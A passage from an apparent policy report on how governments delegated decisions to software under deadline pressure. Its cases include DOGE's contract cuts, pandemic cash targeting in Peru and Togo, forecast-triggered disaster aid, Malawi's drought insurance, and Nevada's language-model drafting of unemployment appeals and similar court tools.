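These spending decisions are better evidence than pandemic cases of how deadlines affect human review. In a pandemic, caseloads, staffing and rules may all change in the same month, so it is hard to isolate the effect of having less time. The VA had roughly the same contracts in March 2025 as in January, but by then DOGE had arrived and the department had a 30-day deadline. Within those 30 days, a programmer built a tool that read only the first few pages of each contract.

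The humanities grants fit this explanation less well. DOGE had about 15 working days between its first meeting with the endowment's leaders and the first notices. Fox and Cavanaugh could have divided the 1,162 short descriptions between them and read them all in about 14 days, at ten minutes each. They did not need to, because staff had already rated every one of those grants. Fox used ChatGPT to look for a different answer to a question that people had already considered, rather than to fill a gap in human review.

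Cavanaugh also testified that DOGE generally acted quickly "to avoid Government employees dragging their feet on cancellations". If so, avoiding human review was partly a reason for the haste, and not just a result of it. Short deadlines can reduce review unintentionally, but officials who find review inconvenient can also set them to get around it. A researcher who found that urgent decisions receive less checking would therefore need to know who had made them urgent.

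### Pressure passed down

A policy that one part of government chooses freely can still be an outside shock to another, as happened at the VA. In 2025, Trump officials aimed to cut about 80,000 jobs there, and Lavingia said the department had a hiring freeze. Yet his tool flagged more than 500 contracts on the grounds that VA staff could easily do the work themselves. Cancelling those contracts would have given more work to a shrinking workforce.

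Meanwhile, officials were looking for ways to automate the department's other work. In March 2025 a senior VA official wrote to DOGE about disability claims. The department receives more than 2 million of these a year and takes 130 days on average to decide each one. A small pilot had allowed the VA to process 3% of recent claims in under 30 days. The official wanted to raise this to 30%, or about 600,000 claims a year, and eventually to include all but the most complex claims.

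Automation could be a great improvement for a veteran waiting four months for money. Combined with the job cuts, it could also leave the department as dependent on its software as the appeals agency is. But officials proposed the automation while the job cuts were still a goal, so a staff shortage had not yet forced them to automate.

Congress has put a different kind of pressure on the states, which run the federal food-stamp programme. The federal government has traditionally paid for all the benefits. Under the budget law that Congress passed in July 2025, most states must pay a share from October 2027 if their payment error rate is at least 6%. The share starts at 5% of benefits and rises to 10% at an error rate of 8% and 15% at an error rate of 10%. The national error rate in 2024 was nearly 11%.

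As with the deficit targets of the 1980s, small differences matter. A state that distributes $1 billion a year would owe nothing at an error rate of 5.9% but $50 million at 6.1%, so a state near a threshold has a strong reason to buy software that finds mistakes before payments go out.

How such software affects applicants will depend on what states use it for. The penalty is based on overpayments and underpayments to people who receive food stamps. The government measures wrongful refusals separately and does not count them towards the penalty. A tool that caught arithmetic mistakes would help both the state and its residents, but one that rejected every doubtful application could lower the state's error rate by denying eligible people food stamps.

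The thresholds may also produce better evidence about delegation than the DOGE cases did. States with error rates of 5.9% and 6.1% are likely to have similar caseloads and staff, but only the state at 6.1% faces a bill. If states just above a threshold automate more decisions than states just below it, financial pressure is probably part of the reason. The comparison will be less clear if states that expect to be near a threshold buy the software early to stay under it.

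## Emergency aid allocated by algorithm in the pandemic and in climate disasters

The COVID-19 pandemic put governments under pressure they had not chosen, unlike the VA's 30-day deadline, which the White House set. They had to get money to millions of people who had just lost their incomes, while lockdowns kept officials from visiting homes. Some governments used software to decide whom to pay. For floods and droughts, governments and aid agencies have used automated systems to decide whether conditions are bad enough to release money at all. Because these systems gave out money rather than taking it back, as Robodebt and MiDAS did, their most harmful error was usually leaving people out.

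### Peru's poverty register

Peru already had a system, SISFOH, for classifying households by wealth. According to Gualdi and Ong (2025), in *AI drifting and converting emergency policies*, it sorted households into "not poor", "poor" and "very poor" using criteria including salary, electricity use, private health insurance and vehicle ownership. Gualdi and Ong call the system AI, but judging by these criteria, it looks more like fixed-rule software.

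In 2020 the government used the categories to allocate a one-off payment of 380 soles per household, about $110. It gave priority to poor and very poor urban households in which nobody had a public sector job. Officials designed and delivered the payment in less than two weeks.

SISFOH's categories described how well off people had been before the pandemic. A taxi driver who lost all his fares in the lockdown might still count as "not poor" because he owned a car. This was a case of drift, because the unchanged rules now left out many people who needed help. Peru's comptroller general found errors affecting nearly 10% of recipients. That percentage is a poor measure of how many families the government wrongly left out, since those families never became recipients.

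The government created more payments for groups the first one had missed, such as the self-employed and rural households, without rebuilding SISFOH. Officials now used SISFOH's data to find people who were not poor. A former minister recalled that, to pay informal workers, officials took the national identity register, removed everyone who still had a formal job, and paid the rest. Gualdi and Ong call this "reverse targeting" and treat it as conversion, because a tool for excluding people was now used to include them. By the end, the payments reached almost everyone.

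Gualdi and Ong conclude that the software first kept the policy from changing and then helped redirect it. Their evidence is six interviews from late 2022, with three former ministers, a former deputy minister and two senior civil servants. All six had helped run the system or the payments, and may have wanted to present their choices as unavoidable. Officials could not have replaced a paper register in two weeks either, so the software may not be why they kept the old categories. For informal workers, the list came from the identity register, not SISFOH. The government also had to approve each new payment, so coverage did not widen without a decision.

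### Ranking phone users in Togo

Togo had no household register to adapt, and its last census, from 2011, did not record wealth. In April 2020 the government launched Novissi, which paid women $22.50 and men $20 a month into mobile money accounts. To decide who was eligible, it used a voter register from late 2019 that listed occupations. Informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé, could claim by dialling a number from a basic phone. About 510,000 people received payments in this phase, which did not use machine learning.

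The government then wanted to reach the rural poor, with $4 million from the charity GiveDirectly. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe the method they helped to design. They started with a model's wealth estimates from satellite images, one for each 2.4-kilometre square of land. They averaged these estimates by canton, Togo's smallest administrative district, to identify the poorest 100 of the country's 397 cantons.

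The next step was to rank people within those cantons. Interviewers phoned thousands of people to ask about their living conditions. The researchers matched the answers to phone company records and trained a model to predict how poor someone was from their phone use. Such records typically include who called whom, when, for how long and through which cell tower, as well as mobile money use (*Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*, 2024). The World Bank's *Prioritizing the poorest and most vulnerable in West Africa* (2021) reports that the model scored 5.7 million people, about 70% of the population, and that 57,000 new recipients were paid. The researchers therefore analysed the records of about 100 people, with names removed, for every person paid at that stage.

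The rural programme had enough money for 29% of the people in the eligible cantons, so Aiken and colleagues estimated how many of the poorest 29% each method would reach, first for that programme and then for a hypothetical national one.

| Method | Reached per 100 of the poorest, rural programme | Reached per 100 of the poorest, national simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 47 | 50 |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 39 | 45 |
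| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 33 | 48 |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 32 | 40 |
| The original rule, informal workers | 22 | 24 |
| The poorest occupations first | 41 | 52 |
| Random selection | 30 | 29 |
| A detailed, up-to-date household register | Not tested | 63 |

The phone model did better in the countryside than any alternative Togo could have used at the time, but it missed 53% of the people it was meant to find. Because the number of payments was fixed, whenever it missed one of them, the payment went to someone less poor. The government had chosen the original rule to help people whom the lockdown had put out of work, and that rule would have done worse than a lottery at finding the poorest. In the national simulation, a rule that anyone could have understood, giving priority to farm workers, did slightly better than the phone model.

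These figures depend on how accurately the researchers measured poverty. In the rural evaluation they estimated it from answers to a phone survey, using a formula that explains only about 48% of the variation in household consumption. They had also trained the phone model to predict the result of that formula, so the comparison may favour the model.

Another measure is how often a method ranks a randomly chosen poor person as poorer than a randomly chosen person who is better off. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the rural programme, the phone model was right 70% of the time and the ranking by prefecture 64%. *Poverty Mapping* (2026) reports a similar test in Afghanistan, in which phone records scored 68% and a survey of household possessions 73%.

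If Togo had moved towards paying everyone, as Peru did, each person would have received less from the same budget. Dividing $4 million among all 154,238 people who registered would give each about $26, while dividing it among 29% of them would give each about $89. Aiken and colleagues calculate that even imperfect targeting does more good than equal payments to everyone, provided the share of people paid is well chosen and an extra dollar matters more to someone poorer.

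### People the model never ranked

The model was only one reason poor people missed out on aid. About 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded, after four tries on average. If 100 poor voters in the eligible cantons had faced these rates, about 40 would have tried, 29 would have succeeded, and the model would have selected 14. The real obstacles overlap, so this is a rough estimate, but most of those who missed out would have done so before their score mattered.

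Phone ownership was also very unequal. In rural areas, 71% of men had a phone but only 33% of women did. Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but they could test this only in households with a phone.

The model also quickly became less accurate. When the researchers used a model or phone records about 18 months old, the share of payments going to the right people fell by 10% to 14%, which would cancel out most of the advantage over choosing poor districts. An agency that reused the model in the next emergency without another survey might gain little from it.

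J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data* describes a later study of four countries, in which phone records predicted lasting wealth better than they predicted food security or mental health. Like SISFOH, the phone model was therefore better suited to finding people who had been poor for years than people whom the crisis had just made poor.

J-PAL, a research network whose members developed the method, reports that the rural phase enrolled 138,500 people and that recipients had more secure access to food and better mental health. The Novissi platform is now part of a permanent national welfare project. GiveDirectly has adapted the targeting method for Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In a 2025 pilot that reached 12,800 households in the Malawian city of Mzuzu, digital targeting cut the time to deliver aid from nine months to three and a half and reduced operating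 costs by 40%.

Togo fits the first two predictions better than most cases in this report. An external shock led the government to adopt a new tool, and the tool outlasted the shock. But a charity spread the method abroad through separate projects, which differs from an agency quietly extending its own system. The method may also have survived because it was cheaper than the alternatives.

### Paying when a river is forecast to flood

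Aid agencies usually raise money after a disaster, once they can show donors the damage. With a forecast-based payment, they agree in advance on a forecast threshold, a budget and a list of actions, and the money is released when the threshold is crossed.

The United Nations tested emergency aid triggered by flood forecasts on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh in 2020. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes two thresholds, both measured at a single gauging station. The first required a forecast that the river was more than 50% likely to exceed 100,000 cubic metres a second, a flow expected about once in five years, for three days in a row. The second was a forecast water level of 20.35 metres, 0.85 metres above the government's danger level.

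The Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh* reports that the heads of the UN agencies in the country endorsed the plan for the pilot on 25 June, and the UN's emergency relief coordinator approved it the next day. On 4 July the forecast crossed the first threshold, which released money from a UN emergency fund to the agencies. On 11 July it crossed the second, and the World Food Programme (WFP) began paying households on 14 July, three days before the predicted peak. During the 2019 floods, cash from the same fund had arrived 100 days after the peak.

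Each household received 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks of food. WFP used the forecast to decide when to pay, but chose the recipients from old lists of vulnerable families because pandemic restrictions prevented a new survey. It aimed to help 40,000 households, reached 38,000 by phone and paid 23,434. To save time, WFP had hired only one of the country's 16 mobile payment companies, and thousands of families missed out because they had no active account with it.

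Pople and colleagues also used those families as a comparison group. About three months later, children in the households selected for payment were 5% more likely to have eaten at least three meals the previous day, and adults reported 18.7% higher life satisfaction. In a smaller survey, the selected households were 62% less likely to report having gone a whole day without food during the flood. They were also more likely to have moved people and livestock to safety, perhaps because they had cash or because the payment warned them of the flood.

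WFP did not assign the payments at random. The recipients were slightly better educated than non-recipients, and the researchers had no data on their wealth before the flood. The main comparison is between early cash and no cash, so it is weak evidence that early cash works better than the same amount paid three months later.

Niger's government estimates whether crops have had enough water using an index based on a water balance model from the UN's food agency. According to the World Bank's *Tackling food insecurity with satellites and cash*, the government pays affected households if the index ends the growing season at least 10% below its long-term median. This first happened in November 2021, and 15,400 households received monthly payments from March 2022, three to five months earlier than aid usually arrives.

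*The Earlier the Better?* (Pople, Premand and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Niger that compared payments before the lean season, when food from the last harvest runs short, with the traditional later payments. The team's slides, *Le plus tôt, le mieux?*, report that the early payments tended to have a larger effect. The programme is still small. The World Bank counts 5,000 households in its second year, compared with 370,000 in Niger that received emergency payments during the pandemic.

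### Losses that the index misses

Parametric insurance works like a forecast-based payment, except that an insurer provides the money in return for a premium. The insurer pays according to a measurement, such as rainfall, instead of inspecting the damage as in ordinary insurance, so nobody has to visit thousands of farms. The disadvantage is basis risk, the chance that the measurement does not match the losses. A farmer can then receive nothing after losing her harvest, or the insurer can pay when there was no loss.

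Suppose a country has two equally important farming regions, and its policy pays 10 million crowns when average rainfall is below 70% of normal. The table shows three possible years and adds a second policy with a threshold of 80%.

| Year | Rain in north | Rain in south | Average | Harvest | Pays below 70% | Pays below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 75% | Fails in south | No | Yes |
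| 2 | 65% | 65% | 65% | Adequate, rain came at the right time | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 78% | 78% | 78% | Adequate | No | Yes |

The first policy pays nothing in the year when half the country loses its crop, and 10 million in a year with an adequate harvest. Raising the threshold to 80% would help the south in the first year, but the insurer would also pay in the third and charge a higher premium to cover it. Measuring each region separately would correct the first year's error without adding a payment in the third. The second year's error would remain because the index does not measure when the rain falls.

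*The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the campaign group ActionAid, describes an earlier four-year scheme in Malawi, backed by Britain and the World Bank, that based payouts on average national rainfall. The scheme never paid out, despite droughts, because enough rain always fell elsewhere in the country to keep the average above the threshold.

### Malawi's disputed insurance claim

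In 2015 Malawi paid $4.7 million for a drought policy from African Risk Capacity, an insurer linked to an agency of the African Union. The insurer's model used satellite rainfall estimates to calculate whether the maize crop had received enough water. It then used fixed population data to estimate how many people the drought had affected and what it would cost to help them. Under the contract, Malawi would receive up to $30 million if the model put the number affected above 1.39 million and the cost above $58.58 million.

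A severe drought followed, and the president declared a state of emergency in April 2016. In May, the government, UN agencies and charities estimated that 6.5 million people would need food aid. The model's figure was 20,594, so the insurer owed nothing.

African Risk Capacity (2016) found that its satellite data agreed with Malawi's rain gauges. The error came from the model's assumption that farmers grew maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature, when many had switched to a 90-day variety. A 30-day dry spell takes up a third of a 90-day season but less than a quarter of a 130-day one, and the shorter season leaves less time for later rain to make up for it. Reeves reports that correcting the maize type raised the estimate from 20,594 people to about 2 million.

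The insurer then issued an amended policy and agreed to pay $8.1 million. It announced the payment in November 2016, and Malawi received the money in January 2017. The government had planned for a payment in May so that it could start distributing food by August. The $8.1 million was about 2% of what the government expected the response to cost ($395 million), and even the maximum payout would have covered less than 8%.

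The two sides still disagree about what went wrong. African Risk Capacity maintains that the model was sound and that Malawi and the insurer had set it up with wrong information. The broadcaster VOA reported that African Risk Capacity rejected ActionAid's findings. Reeves, who opposes this kind of insurance for poor countries, argues that the model also left out rising food prices and the effects of earlier bad harvests. About 2.8 million Malawians had already been short of food the year before, which partly supports his objection but also makes the 6.5 million figure a poor test of a policy meant to cover one drought.

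The rainfall data were accurate, so better weather forecasting would not have prevented the mistake. Nor would it have done much for the families in Bangladesh who had the wrong payment account. Machine learning may give agencies earlier warnings of floods and droughts, but someone still has to find out what farmers planted and how to pay them.

### Which approach is easier to correct

Before anyone needs the money, officials can test a trigger against past floods, compare the cost of different thresholds and publish the one they choose. But there may be little time for this review, and it may miss problems. In Bangladesh, the first trigger came only nine days after the UN agencies endorsed the plan. In Malawi, an early analysis by the insurer suggested that its staff had missed the change in maize partly because they had focused on making the model fit past droughts.

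Triggers are designed to be hard to change once a disaster begins, because reopening the rule would use up the time it was supposed to save. The Malawian policy had no set procedure for reviewing a decision not to pay. A senior official told ActionAid that the insurer at first refused to reconsider, while the insurer said there had been no negotiation, only an agreement to change the reference crop. Germany, one of the insurer's main financial backers, did not want to set a precedent for renegotiating payouts after the fact. A review procedure agreed in advance, with money set aside for obvious failures, would have made the error easier to correct but the insurance more expensive.

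Governments could change pandemic targeting more easily while it was under way. Peru added payments for groups it had missed, and Togo dropped its occupation rule when it extended aid to the countryside. Both governments had improvised their rules and could revise them without an insurer's consent. Peru could also afford to add recipients, which was much simpler than deciding whom to remove.

Errors in a trigger are easier to prove, however. The gap between 20,594 people and 6.5 million was obvious to anyone who saw both numbers, and one correction changed the result for the whole country. In Togo, the researchers needed a survey of almost 9,000 people to learn that the model missed about half of the poorest. Irene Walsh could at least point to a text message on page 41, but a woman whom the Togo model ranked too high could not easily have shown why, because her score depended on a complex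 combination of calls, texts and payments.

I think pandemic targeting left more room for correction during the emergency, at least for whole groups of people, while triggers left more room before and after it. Neither gave individuals much basis for challenging a decision. A Malawian farmer whose crop had failed could not make her own claim under the national policy, however strong her evidence.

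The argument for allocating aid by algorithm, in both the pandemic and climate disasters, is that it got money to people sooner than officials could have by the usual methods. The strongest evidence is from Bangladesh, where cash arrived before the flood peaked instead of 100 days afterwards. Peru paid within two weeks using a register it already had, and Togo reached hundreds of thousands of people without face-to-face contact. For a family with no income or food, an imperfect payment this week may be worth more than a carefully assessed one months later.

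Much of that speed, however, came from mobile money and funds agreed in advance rather than from delegating a difficult judgement to software. Togo's first and largest phase used a voter list and a simple rule. People registered for the machine-learning phase only in November and December 2020, at least seven months after the programme began, and most of the delay came before anyone could use the model. In that phase, the model mainly helped direct a small budget towards poorer people.

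Malawi did not renew its policy for the following season but later bought drought cover from the same group. AP's *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought* (2024) reports that a payment arrived in August 2024, five months earlier in the farming calendar than the disputed payment.

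## Appeals and court backlogs: automated dispute resolution after the pandemic

A Malawian farmer could not appeal against the drought model, but an American refused unemployment benefits can ask for a hearing. During the pandemic, a surge in claims strained benefit offices, and the resulting surge in disputes strained hearings too. If an examiner overlooks the text message on page 41 of Irene Walsh's file, an appeal is her best chance of getting someone to read it. Nevada wants to use a language model for part of the reading in appeals.

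### Nevada's 40,000 appeals

Nevada depends heavily on tourism and entertainment, which shut down in 2020. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* reports that weekly benefit claims rose from about 20,000 to 200,000. Congress also created a new pandemic programme with its own rules, so some people applied to the wrong programme and states paid some claimants the wrong amount. By 2023 Nevada had more than 40,000 appeals waiting.

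State employees called referees decide these appeals. A referee hears evidence from both sides and writes a decision, which can take 15 minutes in a simple case or a whole day if there are many witnesses. Carl Stanfield, the head of information technology at Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR), told Route Fifty that adding staff was not necessarily the solution, because the work requires specialists who know the law.

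DETR first discussed using AI for this work during a sales call with Google in 2023, according to Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. This fits John Kingdon's account of policy windows. A state board approved the contract in August 2024.

The process starts with a hearing by video call, which software transcribes. The system then searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals for relevant passages. A language model uses these passages, the transcript and the evidence to draft a ruling that recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim. The referee signs the draft if they agree with it and otherwise revises it, after which DETR investigates the discrepancy. Unlike Michigan's MiDAS, which fully automated its fraud findings, this system leaves the decision to a referee.

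### Conflicting accounts of the launch

Officials have given inconsistent accounts of when the tool came into use. The backlog, meanwhile, fell steadily.

| Date | Appeals waiting | Reported status of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | More than 40,000 | Talks with Google begin |
| June 2024 | More than 10,000 | Contract expected in July |
| September 2024 | Fewer than 5,000 | Contract approved, launch expected within months |
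| May 2025 | "Pretty much caught up" | Officials describe it as in use |
| March 2026 | Backlog has subsided | Launch expected within weeks |

The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*, the source of the June 2024 figure, also reports that only about 1,500 of the remaining appeals dated from the pandemic. Three months later, when fewer than 5,000 appeals were left, DETR had run only dozens of tests of the tool. The tool that officials had presented as the solution therefore cannot have cleared most of the backlog, and it's unclear how the state did so.

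In May 2025 Stanfield told Route Fifty that work that used to take a referee hours "now takes five minutes". DETR made similar claims when it entered the tool for an award from an association of state technology officials. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025) lists a reduction of up to 75% in decision time and gives the project's dates as "April 2024 – Present", but includes no sample size or comparison group. It also cites "external validation from the Department of Justice", probably a mistake for the Department of Labor, which sets the federal time limits for unemployment appeals.

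The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* contradicts these claims. It reported in March 2026 that DETR was still testing the tool on old appeals and planned to start using it "in the coming weeks". DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, said that teaching it to rule accurately was "taking a lot longer than we thought". The officials quoted in 2025 may have described test results as if the tool were already in regular use, or they may have been referring to a limited trial.

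It is unclear whether the tool was in use as of October 2026. *Wrong answers, faster*, a hostile opinion column in The Nevada Independent, stated after the March report that DETR had rolled it out, but cited no ruling that the tool had helped to write. DETR does not appear to have published a count of live decisions. The safest conclusion is that Nevada intended to start using the tool in spring 2026 and may have done so.

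By then the original reason for the project had gone. Nevada's unemployment rate was 5% in July 2026, according to Nevada DETR's *DETR Releases July Jobs Report* (2026), compared with an estimated 30% in April 2020. Stanfield has given another reason to continue, that the state should not be "caught flat footed again" in the next disaster. This is sensible, since an agency can test a tool more carefully before a surge than during one, but it also means that the end of a crisis is no reason to stop.

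The Nevada case therefore gives only weak support to the prediction that tools outlast a crisis, because the tool may never have been used to decide a pandemic appeal. DETR also delayed the launch for more than a year because the drafts were not accurate enough, and it dropped a separate AI project for invoices because the project did not deliver the promised benefits. The agency seems to have cancelled that project on its own, which counts against the prediction that reversals come from outside. The cancellation might have gone unreported if a journalist had not been writing about the appeals tool.

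### When a draft saves time

In 2024 Stanfield said that a referee needed an average of three hours to review a hearing and write the decision, compared with five minutes for the AI. The five-minute figure did not include human review. By March 2026 a DETR spokesperson was estimating that review would add 10 to 30 minutes, while officials put the process without AI at 10 minutes to several hours.

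At those rates, a decision that a referee could write in 10 minutes would take 15 to 35 minutes with the tool. She could do other work for the five minutes while the model writes, but she would still save no time. On a decision that would take her three hours to write, she would save at least two and a half hours.

Some drafts will be wrong, and she may then have to write the decision herself after reviewing the draft. Suppose she needs t minutes to write a decision unaided and v minutes to review a draft, and has to start again on a share p of drafts. The tool saves her time on average only if

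v + p·t < t, that is, when t > v/(1 − p).

If a reviewer rejects 10% of drafts, a 30-minute review saves time on average only in cases that would otherwise take more than 33 minutes. If she rejects 25%, the threshold rises to 40 minutes.

An agency might therefore save more time by not using the tool for simple cases. If 60 of 100 appeals need 15 minutes each and the other 40 need three hours each, referees working alone would spend 8,100 minutes on them. If reviewing a draft takes 30 minutes and referees reject 10% of drafts, using the tool for every case would reduce the total to 3,810 minutes, while using it only for the three-hour cases would reduce it to 2,820.

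Claimants' waiting time would not fall by the same proportion, because the tool does not shorten the hearing. If a hearing and the written decision take an hour each, cutting the writing to 20 minutes lets a referee finish 1.5 times as many cases, not three times as many. DETR's award entry nevertheless uses the 75% figure both for the time it takes to prepare a case and for the time claimants wait.

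Gizmodo put Nevada's contract at $1 million, while Dawn Edelman's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024), in a Fordham University law journal, gave roughly $1.38 million. The Nevada Independent reported a total of $2.6 million by March 2026, of which the state had spent about $1.1 million. These figures may cover different periods or services. If a referee's time costs $60 an hour and the tool saves an hour per appeal, Nevada would need to use it for about 43,000 appeals to recover $2.6 million, roughly the size of the 2023 backlog. This estimate counts only staff time and leaves out the value of a faster decision to claimants, which may be far more than $60 for someone behind on the rent.

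Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the tool would save time only "if the review is very cursory". That overstates the problem for a three-hour case, in which even a 30-minute review saves a lot of time. But the tool saves the most time in the cases that are hardest to check. At 150 spoken words a minute, a five-hour hearing produces a transcript of about 45,000 words, which takes three hours to read at 250 words a minute. A referee who spends 30 minutes reviewing the draft must rely mostly on her memory of the hearing.

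She does at least remember the testimony, so she is much better placed than an examiner who has seven minutes to read Walsh's file for the first time. If the draft arrived the same afternoon, the testimony would also still be fresh in her mind. If the agency later let someone else review the draft, perhaps to clear another backlog, it would lose this advantage even though the rule that a human must sign would not have changed.

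### What 90% accuracy means

Nevada's contract requires a 90% success rate, measured by how often state workers judge the tool's decision correct. DETR wants the actual rate to be somewhat higher. In testing, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the appeal documents. Sewell said DETR had fixed both problems, but no outside evaluator seems to have confirmed this.

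Agreement with state workers is a reasonable first test, but it is not the same as accuracy. Two referees may disagree about whether Walsh had good cause to leave, and DETR has not published how often its referees agree with one another. It also matters whether the workers reached their own view before they saw the tool's ruling, because a persuasive ruling may lead them to accept a result they would not have reached alone.

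A program can have a high accuracy rate even if all its errors fall on one group of appellants. If 80% of appeals in a test set had failed, a program that rejected every appeal would match the outcome 80% of the time while failing everyone who deserved to win. Accuracy rates from small tests are also imprecise. A tool that got 45 out of 50 cases right would score 90%, but its long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%.

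At exactly 90% accuracy, 100 of every thousand drafts would be wrong. If referees caught 70 of these and introduced no new errors, 30 wrong decisions would go out. That would be better than referees working alone if they made 50 mistakes per thousand decisions, but worse if they made 10. Neither the share of wrong drafts that referees catch nor their own error rate is public, so the 90% requirement can't show whether claimants would be better off.

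Undetected errors could be hard to correct later. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court cannot replace a referee's findings of fact with its own. If the model invented a statement by Walsh's manager and the referee missed it, a court might have to accept it as fact. A court has more freedom to correct a mistake about the law.

Nevada does not require claimants to consent before the tool processes their appeals, and according to the critical column in The Nevada Independent, it was unclear whether the state would tell them. Telling claimants would help them know to look for an invented statement or a missing document. State senator Dina Neal, whose bill on AI oversight failed in 2025, plans to introduce another in 2027.

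In The Nevada Independent's *You're mad at policy, not AI*, David Colborne argues instead that faster software will not help much while the rules remain so complicated. He recalls a New Jersey official who brought 7,119 pages of federal unemployment rules to a hearing. Simpler rules could prevent some disputes, which no drafting tool can do. But most of the rules are federal, so Nevada could not rewrite them alone, and it still worked through its backlog while they were in force.

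Utah has given a language model a smaller task. Novatio Solutions' *Novatio Deploys AI-Powered Adjudication Assistant to Help Utah Modernize Unemployment Claims Processing* (2026), a vendor's press release, describes software that questions claimants and prepares summaries and timelines for the staff who make the first decision on a claim. The company says the software went from concept to use in nine weeks, while Nevada had spent more than two years on its tool. Gathering facts is probably easier to automate than writing a ruling. The release contains no accuracy figures, and the Utah official it quotes says only that the project "has the potential" to reduce follow-up calls.

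### Court backlogs in England and Germany

The number of open cases in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, rose from about 38,000 at the end of 2019 to nearly 80,000 in September 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice. The backlog had begun to grow before the pandemic, partly because the government had limited the number of days judges could sit. The pandemic then closed courtrooms and slowed jury trials, and a barristers' strike in 2022 added to the backlog.

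The ministry's *AI Action Plan for Justice* (2025) covers tools for transcription, summaries, document searches and scheduling, and leaves judgments to judges. A tool like Nevada's would not help much with Crown Court verdicts, because juries don't give written reasons. The Crown Court mainly needs judges, lawyers and usable courtrooms. If a courtroom loses 20 of its 200 available days to trials that cannot start, recovering half of those days through better scheduling would increase its working time by about 6%, which would be useful but would not clear a backlog that has doubled.

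Some British judges also use AI to prepare decisions. In 2025 the tax tribunal judge Christopher McNall disclosed that he had used a language model to summarise documents in *VP Evans v HMRC*, a procedural dispute that he decided without a hearing. He chose a case in which he did not have to judge anyone's honesty, and he took responsibility for the decision. Criminal trials often depend on whether a witness is telling the truth, so fewer of them are suited to this use of AI.

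After the Volkswagen emissions scandal, thousands of car owners sued manufacturers in German civil courts, often through law firms that filed long and nearly identical documents. The higher regional court in Stuttgart worked with IBM on a tool called OLGA, which sorts appeals by details such as the type of engine and helps judges find similar cases. IBM has claimed that OLGA cut processing time by more than half, but a vendor's estimate is weak evidence without a comparison of similar cases handled with and without the tool.

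Frankfurt's local court tested a tool called Frauke for claims against airlines, which are numerous because the city has Germany's largest airport. EU law sets fixed compensation for many long delays, so the cases often depend on the same few facts. Frauke extracts details such as the flight number and the length of the delay, then suggests passages from the court's earlier judgments to help with drafting. The judge decides which passages fit.

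These mass claims are better suited to automation than most unemployment appeals, since a judge can check a flight number in seconds. The pressure on the German courts came mainly from corporate misconduct and from firms that specialise in filing claims, so the German case is not evidence that the pandemic caused delegation. Frauke draws its text from earlier judgments written by human judges, which limits the risk of fabricated content, though a judge could still choose a passage that doesn't fit.

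### Online courts and imaginary robot judges

China opened its first specialised internet court in Hangzhou in 2017 and two more in Beijing and Guangzhou in 2018. They hear disputes about online shopping, loans and copyright, and the parties can file documents and attend hearings online. China created these courts partly because one reform had reduced the number of judges from roughly 210,000 to 120,000 by 2017, while another had made it easier to file a case. The pandemic later encouraged other Chinese courts to hold remote hearings.

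In 2019 the Beijing Internet Court introduced an animated "AI judge" with a synthetic voice. It answered procedural questions and helped people with filing, though some foreign reports gave the impression that it decided cases. China's Supreme People's Court said in 2022 guidance that AI must not replace judges and that its output is for reference only. Courts have since given language models more substantial work. In 2024 Shenzhen's intermediate court launched a system that analyses case files and drafts judgments for judges to review. Outsiders have little information on how often judges change the drafts.

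Estonia did not replace judges with software, although people still cite it as a country that did. In 2019 *Wired* reported that the justice ministry wanted an AI system to decide small claims of up to €7,000, and the story spread widely. In 2022 the ministry published a correction, *Estonia does not develop AI Judge*, saying that it had no such project and was looking for ways to automate procedural steps.

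The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, handles disputes online but leaves decisions to people. It began accepting disputes between apartment owners and their building associations in 2016 and small claims in 2017. A fixed-rule questionnaire first helps people understand their legal position and gives them template letters for settling the matter themselves, which can keep simple disputes out of the queue. If they cannot settle it, they can negotiate online, and then a staff member tries to help them reach an agreement. A tribunal member decides the remaining cases, usually from written evidence, and publishes the reasons.

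| System | What the software does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada appeals | Drafts a ruling | Referee |
| Utah claims | Gathers facts and summarises | Benefits staff |
| Crown Court plans | Transcribe, search and help schedule | Judge and jury |
| OLGA, Stuttgart | Sorts similar cases | Judges |
| Frauke, Frankfurt | Extracts facts and suggests text | Judge |
| Shenzhen court | Drafts a judgment | Judge |
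| British Columbia tribunal | Guides the parties | Tribunal member |

The last column records formal authority. Effective authority is harder to establish, particularly in Nevada and Shenzhen, where the software proposes a complete decision.

### A trial Nevada could run

Governments and vendors produced almost all the performance figures for these systems. None of the figures for Nevada, Utah or the German tools comes from an independent test of accuracy or a comparison with similar cases that people handled without the software. Comparing Nevada's waiting times in 2021 with those after the tool's launch in 2026 would be especially misleading, because the backlog fell by more than 35,000 cases before the tool was ready.

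Nevada could instead choose at random which new appeals receive a draft. Experienced referees could then decide a sample from each group again, using the full recordings and documents, without knowing which appeals had received a draft. If the original decisions were wrong 5% of the time without a draft and 10% with one, a sample of about 430 appeals from each group would have an 80% chance of revealing the difference. Counting successful appeals to a higher body would be cheaper, but it would miss errors in cases where the claimant gave up.

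At an hour per case, referees would need 860 hours to review both samples, or about half a year of one person's time. That would have been hard to justify when 40,000 people were waiting for a decision, but it should be feasible now that the backlog is gone.

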